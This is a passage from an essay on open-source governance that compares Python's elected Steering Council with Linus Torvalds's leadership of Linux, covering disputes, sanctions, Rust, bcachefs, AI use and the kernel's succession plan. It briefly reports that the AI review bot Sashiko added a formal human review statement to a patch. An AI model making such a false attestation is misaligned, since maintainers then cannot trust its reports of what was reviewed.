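Voters do replace council members, but they choose from a small group. *Steering Council results* noted that three of the five winners were starting their sixth terms. Python had elected only eight councils by then. Ostrowski was the only newcomer. Warsaw, who had argued for a single leader in 2018, is one of the council's regular members. If the next election follows the same calendar as the previous two, voting for the 2027 term will close in December 2026.

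### Removing the global interpreter lock

The council's hardest technical decision looked a lot like Warsaw's example of a question that committees can't answer. Python's global interpreter lock lets only one thread (a strand of work) run Python code at a time, so a program can't easily spread its work over several processor cores. Removing the lock makes that possible, but it slows some ordinary programs and requires many maintainers of C extensions to change their code. In PEP 703, the developer Sam Gross proposed making the lock optional.

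The council accepted PEP 703 in 2023 but divided the change into stages. Python would first offer an experimental version without the lock, then a supported but optional one, and might eventually make it the default. The council kept the right to reverse the change if it proved too disruptive.

The meeting summaries Donghee Na published for the council show how it handled the second stage, which it considered as PEP 779. Members began discussing it in depth in March 2025 but waited to decide until they had talked to people at PyCon US in May. In June they worked through the requirements for documentation, performance and a stable C API, and finished their response on the 12th. They spent part of the next two meetings clarifying it.

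Warsaw had feared that a committee would leave things as they were. The five-member council went ahead with the change, although it put off the most disruptive step. This shows that five people can reach a decision, but not that they decide better than one, because a single leader could have staged the change in the same way.

The council still faces long arguments like those that wore van Rossum out. PEP 765 banned certain ways of leaving a `finally` block, the part of a program that cleans up after an error. Shortly before Python 3.14 came out in autumn 2025, some developers asked for the ban to be reversed. The council refused in September and was still working on its reply to the critics in mid-October. In November it discussed settling side questions earlier, before threads grew too long to follow.

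### The suspension of Tim Peters

On 7 August 2024 the council suspended Tim Peters from the core team for three months. Peters, a co-author of PEP 572, had helped choose the voting method in 2018. The suspension followed an argument on Python's forum about changes to the Python Software Foundation's bylaws. The council acted on a recommendation from the foundation's Code of Conduct Work Group. The council had suspended core developers before, but this time it announced the decision without naming Peters.

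Ethan Furman, another core developer, called for a vote of no confidence in the whole council. In *Calling for a Vote of No Confidence* he objected that colleagues who did not know the name could only guess why somebody had vanished. Without examples of the bad behaviour, they could not learn from the case or judge whether the penalty was fair. He added that before he felt able to post, he had to accept that he might be suspended too. Another critic wrote in *Three month suspension for a Core Developer* that the evidence would have been far too weak against anyone, however long they had served. Peters himself returned to the subject in January 2025, writing in *The horse's mouth* that supporters of the ban "studiously avoid addressing the claimed violations".

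Defenders replied that publishing the details would expose the people who had complained. Filipe Laíns thought the secrecy was a problem only for those who did not already trust the council. A contributor to the suspension thread suspected that the public would mostly hear one side's account, because people on the other side were afraid of being attacked if they spoke.

Nobody seconded Furman's motion, and he withdrew it after several people pointed out that the next election was only months away. All five council members ran again that winter, and four won. Furman also ran and came seventh of eight candidates, with 31 votes from 76 voters. Peters was back on the electoral roll by then.

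The election shows that most voters did not think the suspension was reason enough to remove the council. It is weaker evidence that they thought the suspension was fair, because they were also judging a year of technical work. They also could not have judged the case well, because the council had kept most of the evidence from them. This is a gap in Python's safeguards, since a vote on a confidential ruling largely measures how much voters already trust the people who made it. Van Rossum's rulings on syntax, by contrast, came with examples that anyone could read.

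The council members also disliked judging conduct cases. One wrote that five people from the same small community were too close to the accused to be the right judges. Another said he had abstained, partly because he could not be unbiased. Several participants wanted to hand conduct cases to the foundation. By June 2025 the foundation was handling a new report and only keeping the council informed, but PEP 13 still lists enforcing the code of conduct among the council's powers.

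### Handing packaging to its own council

The council has given away its power where it could, as Smith and Stufft intended. Separate groups now deal with type annotations, the C API, documentation and security reports. The largest example is packaging, where PEP 772 gives an elected Packaging Council the decisions that van Rossum used to leave to a delegate.

Creating the Packaging Council needed wide agreement. The foundation's board approved it in 2025, and the volunteers who maintain the packaging tools held a vote. The Python Software Foundation (2026) confirmed the approval in *PSF Board Election Dates for 2026* and scheduled the council's first election for September 2026, alongside its own board election. The council has authority over the specifications that let packaging tools work together, according to a summary of the foundation's *Packaging Council Inaugural Election Dates*.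 The two candidates with the most votes serve for two years and the next three for one, so the members' terms never all end at once.

The Packaging Council's voters are members of the Python Software Foundation who say they want to take part, not just the hundred or so people on the core team. A packaging expert can now hold power in Python without belonging to the core team.

### Five people compared with one

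The clearest improvement is in how Python handles departures. When Emily Morehouse and Gregory P. Smith left the council at the end of 2025, the old and new members met that December to hand over unfinished business, which did not happen when van Rossum left. Members can also step aside from a single case, as one did over Peters. PEP 13 requires them to abstain when they have a conflict of interest, while van Rossum was under no such rule.

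The council probably uses more of people's time, though. One member said in 2024 that the council had doubled the length of its meetings and still had more work than it could handle. In July 2025, only three of the five members could attend one meeting, and they put off every decision until the others returned.

It is much harder to tell whether a committee has made Python less coherent. Warsaw and Cannon both valued the consistency of one person's taste, and the council now makes decisions that depend on taste. In October 2025 it chose `lazy` as the keyword for a new way of importing code, after considering several others. Developers can argue about that choice, as they did about the walrus operator, but they have no version of Python from the same years under van Rossum to compare it with.

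A more practical worry is that fewer people are standing for the council. According to *Steering Council election* (2025), there were ten candidates in both 2020 and 2021, eight in each of the next three years, and six in 2025. If only five people stand for the five seats, the core team will have no choice of members, and its remaining check on the council between elections will be a no-confidence vote, which needs two-thirds support.

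## Linux: how Linus Torvalds uses his authority in disputes

Unlike Python, which replaced its leader with a committee, Linux is still led by its creator, Linus Torvalds. He wrote the first version in 1991 and still decides what goes into the official kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and lets other software use it. Each release now contains about 14,000 changes, so he can't follow decisions as closely as Guido van Rossum did for Python. He accepts most changes on the word of people he trusts, and much of his power lies in choosing those people.

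### How a change reaches mainline

Zilin Guan wrote a small patch to fix a video driver that failed to free some memory after an error. The patch's entry in Radix Linux's copy of the kernel's change log has three signatures. Guan signed first, certifying the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. Hans Verkuil, a maintainer of the media subsystem, signed next. Sasha Levin signed last, when he copied the patch into a stable kernel, a finished release that receives only fixes.

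Torvalds's part came between Verkuil's and Levin's, and he doesn't normally sign individual patches. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes the usual route. The author emails the patch to a public list, where other developers criticise it. If the subsystem's maintainer accepts it, it goes into the maintainer's own repository and into linux-next, a daily trial combination of everything waiting for the next release. Torvalds then opens a "merge window" of about two weeks, when senior maintainers ask him to pull their collected patches into mainline. On 4 December 2025, for instance, he merged a batch of media changes in one step. After the window closes, he takes almost nothing but fixes for six to ten weeks, then publishes the release.

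In normal times, only Torvalds merges changes into the mainline kernel. He decides whether to accept each batch, when to release, and which changes to remove if they cause trouble. Subsystem maintainers decide nearly everything else. Of more than 9,500 patches in a 2011 release, Torvalds had picked only 112 himself. LWN's *Weekly Edition for December 18, 2025* (2025) reported that he makes about 30 merges a day during the merge window. He builds the kernel as he goes, and the build fails two or three times per window.

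### How people earn trust

Torvalds earned other developers' trust partly through tedious work. Before he used any revision control, he combined everyone's contributions by hand into a single patch for each release. When he finally adopted a system that recorded the history, other developers were "knocked flat" by how much work this had been, Brown (2026) recalls in *Zack's Kernel News*. Torvalds later wrote Git, now the standard tool for storing code, because almost no other tool could keep up with his work.

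Other developers earn trust from whoever is next above them. Someone who sends good patches and fixes the bad ones may come to maintain a driver, and later a subsystem. Each maintainer vouches for the work of those below, and the chain up to Torvalds usually has no more than two or three links. Torvalds can withdraw trust from a whole group of developers at once. In 2017 the developers of AppArmor, a security component, spent three weeks denying that they had broken something for users. Torvalds told them he would reverse the change and accept nothing more from them until they understood how kernel development worked.

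That message is one of dozens in the Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*, which explains the project's first rule, that changes must not cause regressions. A regression is something that worked with an old kernel and fails with a new one. Torvalds introduced the rule about two decades ago, after a period when fixes kept breaking other things. It applies even when users relied on a bug or ignored the instructions. Whoever causes a regression must fix it or remove the change, preferably within a week. Torvalds allows a few exceptions, mainly for serious security holes and for regressions that nobody reports for years.

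The rule applies to Torvalds's own code too. In 2019 he tidied the code that wakes programs when data arrives through a pipe, a channel between two programs. Some Android apps depended on the old behaviour, through a library that used the feature wrongly, so he restored it in 2021. He then wrote a second patch to limit the extra work this caused, and an automatic test reported that the patch slowed something down. Torvalds didn't understand the report and said the fault was probably his own. He asked for the patch to wait, and Levin (2021), in *[PATCH 5.13 073/127] pipe* agreed to drop it from the stable kernel for the time being.

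Nobody could have punished Torvalds for refusing to comply. But the test is whether a user's system still works, which outsiders can check, and he would find it hard to demand that AppArmor's developers obey the rule if he exempted himself. The weakness is that many of these rules exist only in his emails. In July 2026 a maintainer cited a "policy change" by Torvalds on when to send fixes. Even Leemhuis, the volunteer who tracks regressions for the whole project, had to ask where it came from (*Policy*, 2026).

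### The apology of 2018

For most of Linux's history, Torvalds was much stricter about broken software than about insults. In a message to the Linux kernel mailing list (2009) that is evidently his, he told a developer who defended a faulty change that he was "simply WRONG" and should look in the mirror. Torvalds also admitted that he should have removed the change sooner. Sage Sharp, who maintained the kernel's USB 3.0 code, publicly asked him in 2013 to stop the verbal abuse. Sharp later left kernel development and in 2015 gave its culture as the reason.

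On 16 September 2018 Torvalds apologised for his "flippant attacks in emails", which he called unprofessional and uncalled for, and said he would take time off to get help with understanding people's emotions. The New Yorker had been asking him about complaints that his behaviour drove women away from the kernel. On the same day he adopted a code of conduct, based on one that many other projects used. It replaced a 2015 "Code of Conflict" that had mostly warned contributors to expect criticism. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, finished the release under way and handed the repository back to Torvalds in October.

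The decision went against people who liked the old rules and maintainers who had to enforce new ones that few had seen beforehand. In response to their objections, the project added a document before the release on how to interpret the code of conduct, which relieved maintainers of much of the enforcement. A few opponents said they would withdraw the licence for source code they had already contributed, but lawyers doubted that they could, and the kernel lost no code.

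Torvalds imposed this reform by decree and with little consultation, which is what critics of dictators usually object to. Probably no one else could have done it, since no one in the project had the authority to send him on leave. He has since been milder in what he says about people, though not always about their work. In August 2025 he rejected a late batch of changes for RISC-V processors and called some of it "garbage".

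### Sanctions and the Russian maintainers

In October 2024 Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen people, nearly all with Russian email addresses or employers, from the file that lists the kernel's maintainers, and Torvalds merged the change. Kroah-Hartman's only explanation was "various compliance requirements". He said the people removed could return if they supplied sufficient documentation.

When people protested, Torvalds replied that the removal was "not getting reverted". He blamed Russian trolls for much of the outcry and said that, as a Finn, he would hardly support Russian aggression. He declined to repeat what lawyers had told him. A day or so later James Bottomley, another senior maintainer, explained more fully that nobody could be in the file if their employer was on the US Treasury's sanctions list or controlled by a company on it. Bottomley apologised for how the project had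 handled the matter.

The removed maintainers lost official responsibility for code that some of them had written and looked after for years, though the code itself stayed. They could find a different employer or try to show that the sanctions did not cover them, but no technical argument would help. One of them, Serge Semin, posted a long farewell to his colleagues. Russia's digital ministry talked of building a separate Linux community, which could have copied the software but would have lacked the thousands of developers outside Russia.

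The case shows that American law limits Torvalds's discretion. It doesn't show him yielding against his will, because he plainly sympathised with the policy. He lives in the United States and works for the Linux Foundation, an American organisation, and a fork led from the United States would have faced the same law.

### Two maintainers and the Rust language

Most of the kernel is written in C, a language in which small memory mistakes easily become security holes. Rust prevents many of these mistakes. Torvalds accepted Rust support in 2022 as an experiment, which left unclear how far a maintainer who disliked the language could keep it out.

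In January 2025 a developer proposed Rust code that would let drivers written in Rust use the kernel's DMA functions, which let devices read and write memory directly. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained those functions, rejected the proposal because he thought mixing two languages would make the kernel unmaintainable. He compared the spread of such a mixture to cancer. The Rust developers pointed out that their code was in a separate directory and that they would maintain it themselves.

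Hector Martin led an effort to run Linux on Apple's newer computers and needed Rust drivers for it. He called on Torvalds to decide, and also took the dispute to social media. Torvalds replied on 6 February but addressed only Martin's methods. He told Martin to accept "that maybe the problem is you" and said that the online campaign made him want nothing to do with Martin's approach. Martin gave up his role as a kernel maintainer the next day. A week later he left the Apple project and described himself as burnt out.

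Two weeks after that first reply, Torvalds ruled against Hellwig on the substance. He wrote that a maintainer controls his own code but not who uses it. Hellwig could ignore Rust entirely, he added, but would then have no say over the Rust code. Hellwig soon stepped down as DMA maintainer, and Torvalds merged the disputed code for the next release.

The ruling limited the bargain that Eric Raymond described, since Hellwig's control of his own part of the project did not let him veto what other maintainers did in theirs. This was probably the right decision, because otherwise any maintainer of widely used code could have blocked a decision that Torvalds had made for the whole kernel. But the ruling came late. Martin had asked for one, received a rebuke and left, and within two weeks Torvalds had decided the point much as Martin wanted.

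The experiment itself went well. *Weekly Edition for December 18, 2025* reported that Torvalds agreed at a summit of senior maintainers that month that Rust was no longer experimental after nearly five years. Millions of Android devices were already running some of the kernel's Rust code. Torvalds had made the decision to allow Rust, but Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem, expected to decide himself whether to require it there. Airlie said he was about a year away from refusing new graphics drivers written in C.

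### The removal of bcachefs

Kent Overstreet spent years writing bcachefs, a file system (software that organises data on a disk). Torvalds merged it for Linux 6.7, which came out in January 2024. The merge included the project's entire development history, which *The rest of the 7.2 merge window* puts at 2,800 commits.

Overstreet and Torvalds then quarrelled over timing, because Overstreet kept sending substantial changes during the weeks reserved for fixes. Overstreet argued that people could lose data if they had to wait, and that he knew his own users best. Torvalds thought the rule mattered because every maintainer believes his own case is special. Overstreet also swore at another developer and did not apologise as the committee that enforces the code of conduct wished, so in November 2024 the committee had Torvalds refuse his submissions for one release cycle.

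In June 2025 Overstreet submitted a new data-recovery feature during the period reserved for bug fixes. Torvalds merged it, but wrote that he expected the two of them to part ways in the next merge window. He then accepted no bcachefs changes for version 6.17, marked the code as externally maintained, and deleted it from version 6.18 that autumn.

Overstreet now distributes bcachefs as a separate module that users add to their kernel. This is workable but worse than being part of the kernel, because other kernel developers no longer have to keep their changes compatible with his code. The removal also did some harm to users, even though Linux's first rule is never to break a user's system. Torvalds reduced that harm by leaving the old code in place for one more release. Still, the episode suggests that he will accept some harm to users when he can no longer work with the person responsible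 for the code.

At the December summit he said August and September had not been fun, and Dan Williams, another maintainer, called the affair a "perfect storm".

### "Fork it" or "just walk away"

The AI dispute began as a matter for individual subsystems. At the same summit, the maintainers broadly agreed that a human must be responsible for every patch, whatever tools helped write it. Torvalds discouraged hard rules about disclosing AI use and wanted to see what worked. Jonathan Corbet of LWN reminded the group that it had abruptly lost a proprietary tool, BitKeeper, 20 years earlier and could lose AI tools too. Torvalds called that a "non-argument", because the project would only be back where it had started.

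The sharper disagreement was about Sashiko, an AI system that reviews patches. According to *The role of LLMs in patch review*, Andrew Morton proposed in March 2026 that anyone changing the memory-management code be required to respond to Sashiko's comments. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers under Morton objected. In May the bot added to a patch the formal statement that human reviewers use to vouch for code. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) protested that a tool could not make such a statement and complained about the number of false alarms. Another participant in that Linux kernel mailing list thread replied that Google was paying for the reviews and that each subsystem's maintainer could choose whether to have them.

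Torvalds had reservations about AI. It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* recounts that in 2024 he called it "90 percent marketing". PC Gamer's *'It's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either'* quotes his complaint in May 2026 that duplicate AI reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable". But he did not want the project to take a position against the technology. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, had published recommendations on AI. HotHardware's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds To Anti-AI Devs* reports that Roman Guschin of Google called them "anti-LLM in general", referring to large language models.

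On 14 July Torvalds agreed with Guschin and went further, writing that he was willing to "absolutely put my foot down as the top-level maintainer". He said Linux was not an anti-AI project, and anyone who had a problem with that could fork it or "just walk away." Nobody had to use AI, he wrote, but he would ignore people who argued against others using it. He said the kernel made decisions mainly on technical merit. Windows Central's *Linux is not a "social warrior project," says its creator Linus Torvalds* reproduces his message in full.

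Drew DeVault, a free-software programmer, wrote the most substantial reply, *AI in Linux* (2026). He argued that Torvalds was making a political choice while forbidding political arguments, because AI affects energy use, hardware prices and jobs whether or not its reviews are good. He noted that contributors could once avoid AI by not using it, but are now increasingly expected to answer its comments on their patches. He also called the invitation to fork disingenuous, because Linux is too large for anyone to maintain independently.

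Torvalds is largely right about forking. Even modest independence takes substantial work. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, an industry project that maintains old kernels for power plants and railways, has a five-person kernel team that reviews more than 1,000 patches a month, and it accepts only fixes that are already in Torvalds's mainline kernel. A hostile fork would have to do without those fixes or keep copying them from the project it had rejected. It would also need another name, because Torvalds owns the Linux trademark. The developers who forked Node.js to create io.js took most of its leading contributors with them, but nothing suggests that opponents of AI could do the same with Linux.

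DeVault's charge of hypocrisy is harder to settle. Torvalds can fairly say that a project with thousands of contributors would never finish anything if it had to agree on ethics first. But he ruled that one kind of objection would not count, rather than leaving the question open, and he has an interest in the answer. By October, he had credited the AI tool Claude Code in eight of his own patches, according to *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026).

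### When Torvalds rules and when he waits

In these disputes, Torvalds stepped in when a disagreement crossed subsystem boundaries or challenged a project-wide rule. He let maintainers settle matters within their own subsystems, even when the results were inconsistent. Graphics may soon require Rust while other subsystems can ignore it, and reviews by Sashiko differ in the same way. At the December summit, other maintainers criticised how the graphics developers copied patches between branches. Airlie invited them to design something better but said he doubted they could, and Torvalds did not order him to change.

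Because Torvalds delegates, he avoids much of what wore van Rossum down, but people in a long quarrel can go without an answer. He also seems to react faster to how people behave than to the substance of their dispute. He replied to Martin about social media before he replied to anyone about Rust, and Overstreet lost his place over his working relationships, although few people questioned his technical ability.

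Employers also limit Torvalds's authority, though less visibly than sanctions law does. Companies pay for most kernel development and decide which work gets done. None of them overturned any of these five decisions, but Torvalds can only refuse a company's patch; he cannot make the company write one. Google shipped Rust in Android, which made the case for keeping Rust very hard to rebut, and it supplied the computing credits behind Sashiko. Airlie supported dropping Rust's "experimental" label partly because that would help developers persuade their companies to fund more Rust work.

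### Burnout and the growth figures

Critics say that this system burns people out. Sharp, Martin and Hellwig all gave up kernel roles, and a leading Rust developer, Wedson Almeida Filho, left in 2024 complaining of "nontechnical nonsense". They left one at a time, like the customers of Hirschman's lazy monopolist. Many maintainers also have other duties at work, and AI has added to their workload. When a colleague asked Torvalds in January 2026 how to fix regressions faster without burning out maintainers, he recommended removing the faulty change first and rethinking it later, so that nobody has to work while users pester them. That is sensible advice about bugs, but it doesn't address burnout caused by colleagues.

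Defenders can cite early figures from Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* and later ones from *Some 6.16 development statistics* (Corbet, 2025) and *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026).

| Release | Date | Developers | First-time contributors | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6.11 | March 2005 | 389 | – | – |
| 2.6.30 | June 2009 | 1,150 | – | – |
| 6.16 | July 2025 | 2,057 | 310 | 14,639 |
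| 6.19 | February 2026 | 2,141 | 333 | 14,344 |

The 2,141 developers were a record, up slightly from 2,134 for the previous release. Output has held up since. The merge window for version 7.2, which closed in June 2026, brought in 13,412 changes and was the busiest since the one that added bcachefs.

AI makes the most recent totals harder to interpret, because more changes may no longer mean that more people are willing to contribute. DeVault counted just over 1,200 changes marked as AI-assisted between September 2025 and July 2026, a small share of the changes in several releases. By November, however, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* was reporting that AI-written fixes had outnumbered AI bug reports in one subsystem.

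The kernel's growth rules out the strongest complaint about Torvalds's manner, that it is driving the project into decline. It can't show how many people stayed away, or whether the kernel would have grown faster under someone gentler. Losing even a major contributor barely changes the totals. Overstreet made more changes to version 6.16 than any other developer, and Torvalds removed his file system two releases later, in a version that set a record for the number of developers.

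## Linux: the plan for replacing Torvalds

The kernel project could drop Kent Overstreet's file system without slowing down because little of its other work depended on him. Nearly all of the project's work goes through Torvalds, yet it had no written plan for replacing him until January 2026, more than 34 years after he started it. It's FOSS's *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?* called the plan the project's first formal succession process. The plan is short and names no successor, but it requires a group of senior maintainers to meet quickly and work out what to do.

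### What stood in for a plan

Until then, senior developers relied on an informal understanding of who was second in command. In August 2025 Leemhuis, who tracks the kernel's regressions, wrote on social media that core developers had always regarded somebody as holding that position for more than 20 years, though nobody had written it down. Torvalds names Alan Cox and Andrew Morton as earlier examples. The current second in command is Greg Kroah-Hartman, who finished the 4.19 release while Torvalds was on leave in 2018.

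Leemhuis believed that Kroah-Hartman still had access to the main repository and was one of the people who sign the official release files. Both kinds of access matter. *Who can ship the next release if the maintainer leaves?* (Robertson, 2026) describes a maintainer of PHP_CodeSniffer, a code-checking tool, who could commit changes but had no login for the services that delivered them to users. When the company that owned the repository refused to move it, she forked the project.

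The news site ZDNet put Linux's bus factor at one, because the project assumes that Torvalds will do the final merging. That estimate looks too low if other people can merge changes and publish releases, though they lacked an agreed right to take over permanently.

The understanding may have worked well enough that few people wanted to discuss it. Torvalds said he raised the question at the 2017 Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting of senior kernel developers, and got no reaction. In September 2018 James Bottomley teased him for forgetting the dates of a conference and suggested that summit attendees might elect the next leader. *James Bottomley: Succession Planning* (2018) summarizes the exchange, which was full of jokes. Torvalds remarked that the best time for a palace coup was when the old dictator was away, but he also asked for real proposals. Bottomley proposed letting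 the invitees elect two people who could change Torvalds's repository under rules that Torvalds set. Ten days after Bottomley's first message, Torvalds announced his leave, and Kroah-Hartman took over without an election.

### The Tokyo summit

Torvalds told ZDNet's Steven Vaughan-Nichols that the question came up again partly because his contract with the Linux Foundation ran out in the third quarter of 2025. The foundation renewed it, he said, but members of its Technical Advisory Board had discussed the date. Slashdot's *Kernel Community Drafts a Plan For Replacing Linus Torvalds* excerpts the ZDNet report.

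Dan Williams led the discussion at the summit in Tokyo on 10 December 2025, introducing it as "an uplifting subject tied to our eventual march toward death". One maintainer joked that the group should be locked in a room until it could send up white smoke, like the cardinals who elect a pope, and Williams later named the plan's file `conclave.rst`.

Williams (2026) wrote the plan with Jonathan Corbet and posted it to the kernel mailing list on 23 January 2026 as *Documentation: Project continuity*, calling it "a plan for a plan". Less than a day later, Torvalds (2026) replied in the same thread that he would commit the document himself, unchanged. It would normally have gone through the documentation maintainer's repository, but he thought committing something like this directly looked better.

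### How the plan would work

*Linux kernel project continuity*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, sets out a plan for when the people who maintain the mainline repository become unwilling or unable to continue that work, "including facilitating a transition". That phrase suggests that Torvalds could still retire in an orderly way and arrange his own replacement, since the plan is for a case in which he can't or won't do so.

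Suppose Torvalds suddenly became unable to work on Monday 7 December 2026, without having arranged a handover. The organiser of the last Maintainers Summit, or the chair of the Technical Advisory Board as a backup, would have 72 hours, until Thursday 10 December, to open a discussion with everyone invited to that summit. Assuming it went ahead, this would be the summit the Linux Foundation had planned for 8 October in Prague.

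The invitees and the advisory board would then meet, online or in person. The meeting has no set deadline, but it should happen as soon as possible and in a way that lets the most people take part. The organiser would chair it, and the invitees could bring in other maintainers. The group's one aim would be to maximise the "long term health of the project and its community".

If the two weeks run from the day Torvalds became unavailable, a representative would have to announce the "next steps" on the summit's mailing list by Monday 21 December. The announcement could name a new leader or give a timetable for choosing one, since the plan doesn't require a decision within the two weeks. The Linux Foundation, guided by its advisory board, would then support whatever the group had decided.

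If more than 15 months have passed since the last summit, the advisory board decides whom to invite. Counting from the Prague summit, this rule would start to apply in January 2028.

Two weeks is quick for choosing a leader, but it is a long time for the kernel's ordinary work to wait. If Torvalds disappeared at the start of a merge window, the announcement might not come until the window was due to close. The plan appoints no caretaker for that time. Kroah-Hartman would probably step in, as he did in 2018, so the plan still relies on an informal arrangement.

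### What it leaves open

Williams and Corbet's plan sets no voting rule or minimum attendance for the meeting, and it's unclear whether a maintainer brought by an invitee would have an equal say. Python's core developers took five months to choose a council and argued over how to count the ballots. The kernel's maintainers would have to agree on a voting method while the project waited for a leader.

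They would also have to decide whether to have a single leader, since the plan refers to "one or more replacements". They had argued about this in 2018. Daniel Vetter, from the graphics subsystem, asked why Linux needed one leader when shared maintainership worked. Bottomley replied that few subsystems practised it. Others pointed to the code for ARM chips, which three people ran together, and to the x86 code, which a group also ran. Olof Johansson, who had been one of the three on ARM, thought that either arrangement could go wrong but that a group could cope more easily with a badly chosen member. Torvalds agreed that groups had mostly worked, provided their members trusted one another.

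In *Succession Planning*, Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2018) recalled how shared commit access had failed in the media subsystem. About ten years earlier, all its core developers had commit access. This went smoothly for years, until one of them committed a patch that changed every driver and interfered with everybody else's work. Chehab used his position as maintainer to reverse it. He thought a group with no one in charge would have taken months to do the same. Even so, the subsystem needed months or years to recover, and several developers left after the arguments.

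Chehab's example is a good reason to want somebody who can break a deadlock, but it doesn't show that this must be one person with no fixed term. He thought three people might manage if each had a separate area, such as drivers or the core code. Vetter listed more conditions for shared control, including written criteria for accepting changes, compulsory review and heavy automated testing. The kernel's maintainers could hardly put all that in place in two weeks, so at an emergency meeting they would probably favour another single leader.

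The plan also provides no way to remove a leader who wants to stay. It takes effect only when the mainline maintainers are unwilling or unable to continue, so it wouldn't apply to a healthy, willing maintainer who was making bad decisions. Python's core team, by contrast, can vote out its council. Torvalds's contract is the closest thing he has to a term of office, but he led Linux long before the Linux Foundation existed, and losing his salary from the foundation would not by itself end his authority. In 2018 he said he was happy to carry on indefinitely.

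The plan also does not cover the Linux trademark, which Torvalds owns. If a disputed succession split the project, the new leader might have the code and most of the maintainers but no clear right to use the name.

### Is the plan too thin?

Chehab (2026) answered Williams's patch within hours and called it too optimistic for a contingency plan. If nobody could reach the organiser within 72 hours, he wanted any recent summit participant to be able to start the process. He wanted at least 30 people at the meeting, all still active in the last two kernel releases, with people from earlier summits making up any shortfall. He also wanted to delete the 15-month fallback. Organisers had cancelled the 2020 summit, and even with one summit every calendar year the gap could reach 23 months. He feared that in a real disaster the advisory board might have few elected members left, or that the foundation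 might fill it with people who did not understand how the kernel worked.

Miguel Ojeda (2026), who had reviewed the draft, replied that the board would probably hold its elections even without a summit. Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that they couldn't list every scenario, and that the document only recorded the steps for making a new plan if the current one failed. Jiri Kosina (2026), a developer at SUSE, cared less about the details than about having something in writing. He knew of people who believed that the Linux Foundation had a "secret testament", and he expected the document to dispel that belief.

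Kroah-Hartman was right about scenarios, but his point doesn't apply to setting a minimum attendance. Without one, a meeting of six people has the same standing as a meeting of 40, and anyone who disliked the result would have an easy argument against it. Kosina had the better defence of the plan. Before January 2026, a developer outside the inner circle could not have known who was supposed to act if Torvalds died, or when to expect news. Now anyone can tell if the organisers miss a deadline. In December 2026, Robertson cited those published deadlines as something other projects should copy.

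Torvalds had allowed for later changes through the normal route, but the published plan still has the wording of Williams's patch. Nobody has needed to use the plan. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, reported that Torvalds was still issuing test versions of the kernel in September 2026.

### Can anyone replace him?

A more basic doubt is that there may be nobody as good as Torvalds to replace him, whatever the procedure. Someone made this point to Leemhuis in August 2025 about any system that depends on one very good leader. Leemhuis agreed that this was the real problem, but thought Linux had always had one person whom the others trusted enough.

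Torvalds answered that "Greg hasn't always been Greg", meaning that other people held the position before Kroah-Hartman and others will hold it after him. He said a leader must have been around long enough for developers to know how that person works, but that this need not mean 30 years.

This argument is fairly convincing for the routine part of the job, because a successor would mainly need to know whom to trust, and the senior maintainers already know each other well. It is less convincing for disputes. When Kroah-Hartman stood in for Torvalds in 2018, he did not have to make a ruling like the one on Rust without Torvalds coming back to confirm it. A new leader's first such ruling would be the main test of their legitimacy.

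### Who would be in the room

Leemhuis had a different worry about writing a plan. An article in The Register had argued that the project should prepare because companies would try to gain influence when Torvalds left, but Leemhuis's gut feeling was that they would be more likely to use the plan itself to do so. Somebody replied that companies try to gain influence at every opportunity anyway, and that the kernel was too important to go without a plan.

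Companies can buy a place at the summit. The Linux Foundation's *2026 Sponsorship Prospectus* offered seven packages for the Prague meeting, at $20,000 to $30,000 each. Each included one pass to join Torvalds and 40 leading developers, and the foundation advertised "a seat at the table" where they made crucial decisions. It's not clear that these guests could help choose a leader. The continuity plan gives a place only to invitees, and the organisers of the Tokyo summit counted sponsored attendees separately from invitees. But the prospectus also promised sponsors "an invitation", so a company could argue that its guest counts as an invitee.

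Seven guests could not outvote 40 developers. Employers are likely to have more influence through the developers they pay, and the kernel's plan, unlike Python's rules, doesn't limit how many can come from one company. Still, companies could have lobbied the same senior maintainers without a plan, and the document names no heir for them to lobby. Leemhuis's fear is reasonable, but it supports limiting each employer's share of the meeting more than it supports having no written plan.

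The plan also leaves the choice of the next leader to people whom Torvalds helped to select. The joke about a conclave was apt, because popes appoint the cardinals who elect the next pope. Ts'o (2025) wrote in *Maintainers Summit 2025 Call for Topics* that Torvalds had drawn up a list of people for the programme committee to consider for the 30 places at the summit in Tokyo. Kroah-Hartman, the most likely successor, sat on that five-member committee.

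The committee also considered people who were not on Torvalds's list if they proposed a topic. *Call for topics for the 2026 Maintainers Summit*, a notice reposted by LinuxBot, described a good proposal as one of the best ways to get invited to Prague. The elected members of the advisory board would attend the succession meeting even if Torvalds had never listed them.

Letting summit attendees choose the new leader also has a practical advantage. A new leader couldn't force maintainers to send in their work, so the people who run the big subsystems would have to accept the choice, and many of them go to the summit. A vote of all 2,000 or so developers would be more representative, but it would not help a winner whom those maintainers refused to work with. However, the meeting will tend to favour someone who would run Linux much as Torvalds has, because developers who fell out with him, as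 Overstreet did, are unlikely to be there.

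## WordPress and RubyGems: disputes over who controls the servers and the name

If Linux ever split over who should succeed Torvalds, its name and its servers could matter as much as its code. WordPress and RubyGems have already had disputes over who controls these. In both, the people who controlled a server shut others out, and the freedom to copy the code did little to help them.

### The positions Matt Mullenweg holds

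WordPress is free software for building websites, and more than 40% of the web runs on it. Matt Mullenweg created it with Mike Little in 2003, and in 2005 he founded Automattic to build a business on it. Automattic owns WordPress.com, which hosts websites, and WooCommerce, which turns a WordPress site into an online shop. *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this history.

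WordPress.org, a separate site from WordPress.com, distributes the WordPress software and tens of thousands of plugins, or add-ons, mostly from outside developers. Ordinary WordPress sites contact it automatically to check for updates.

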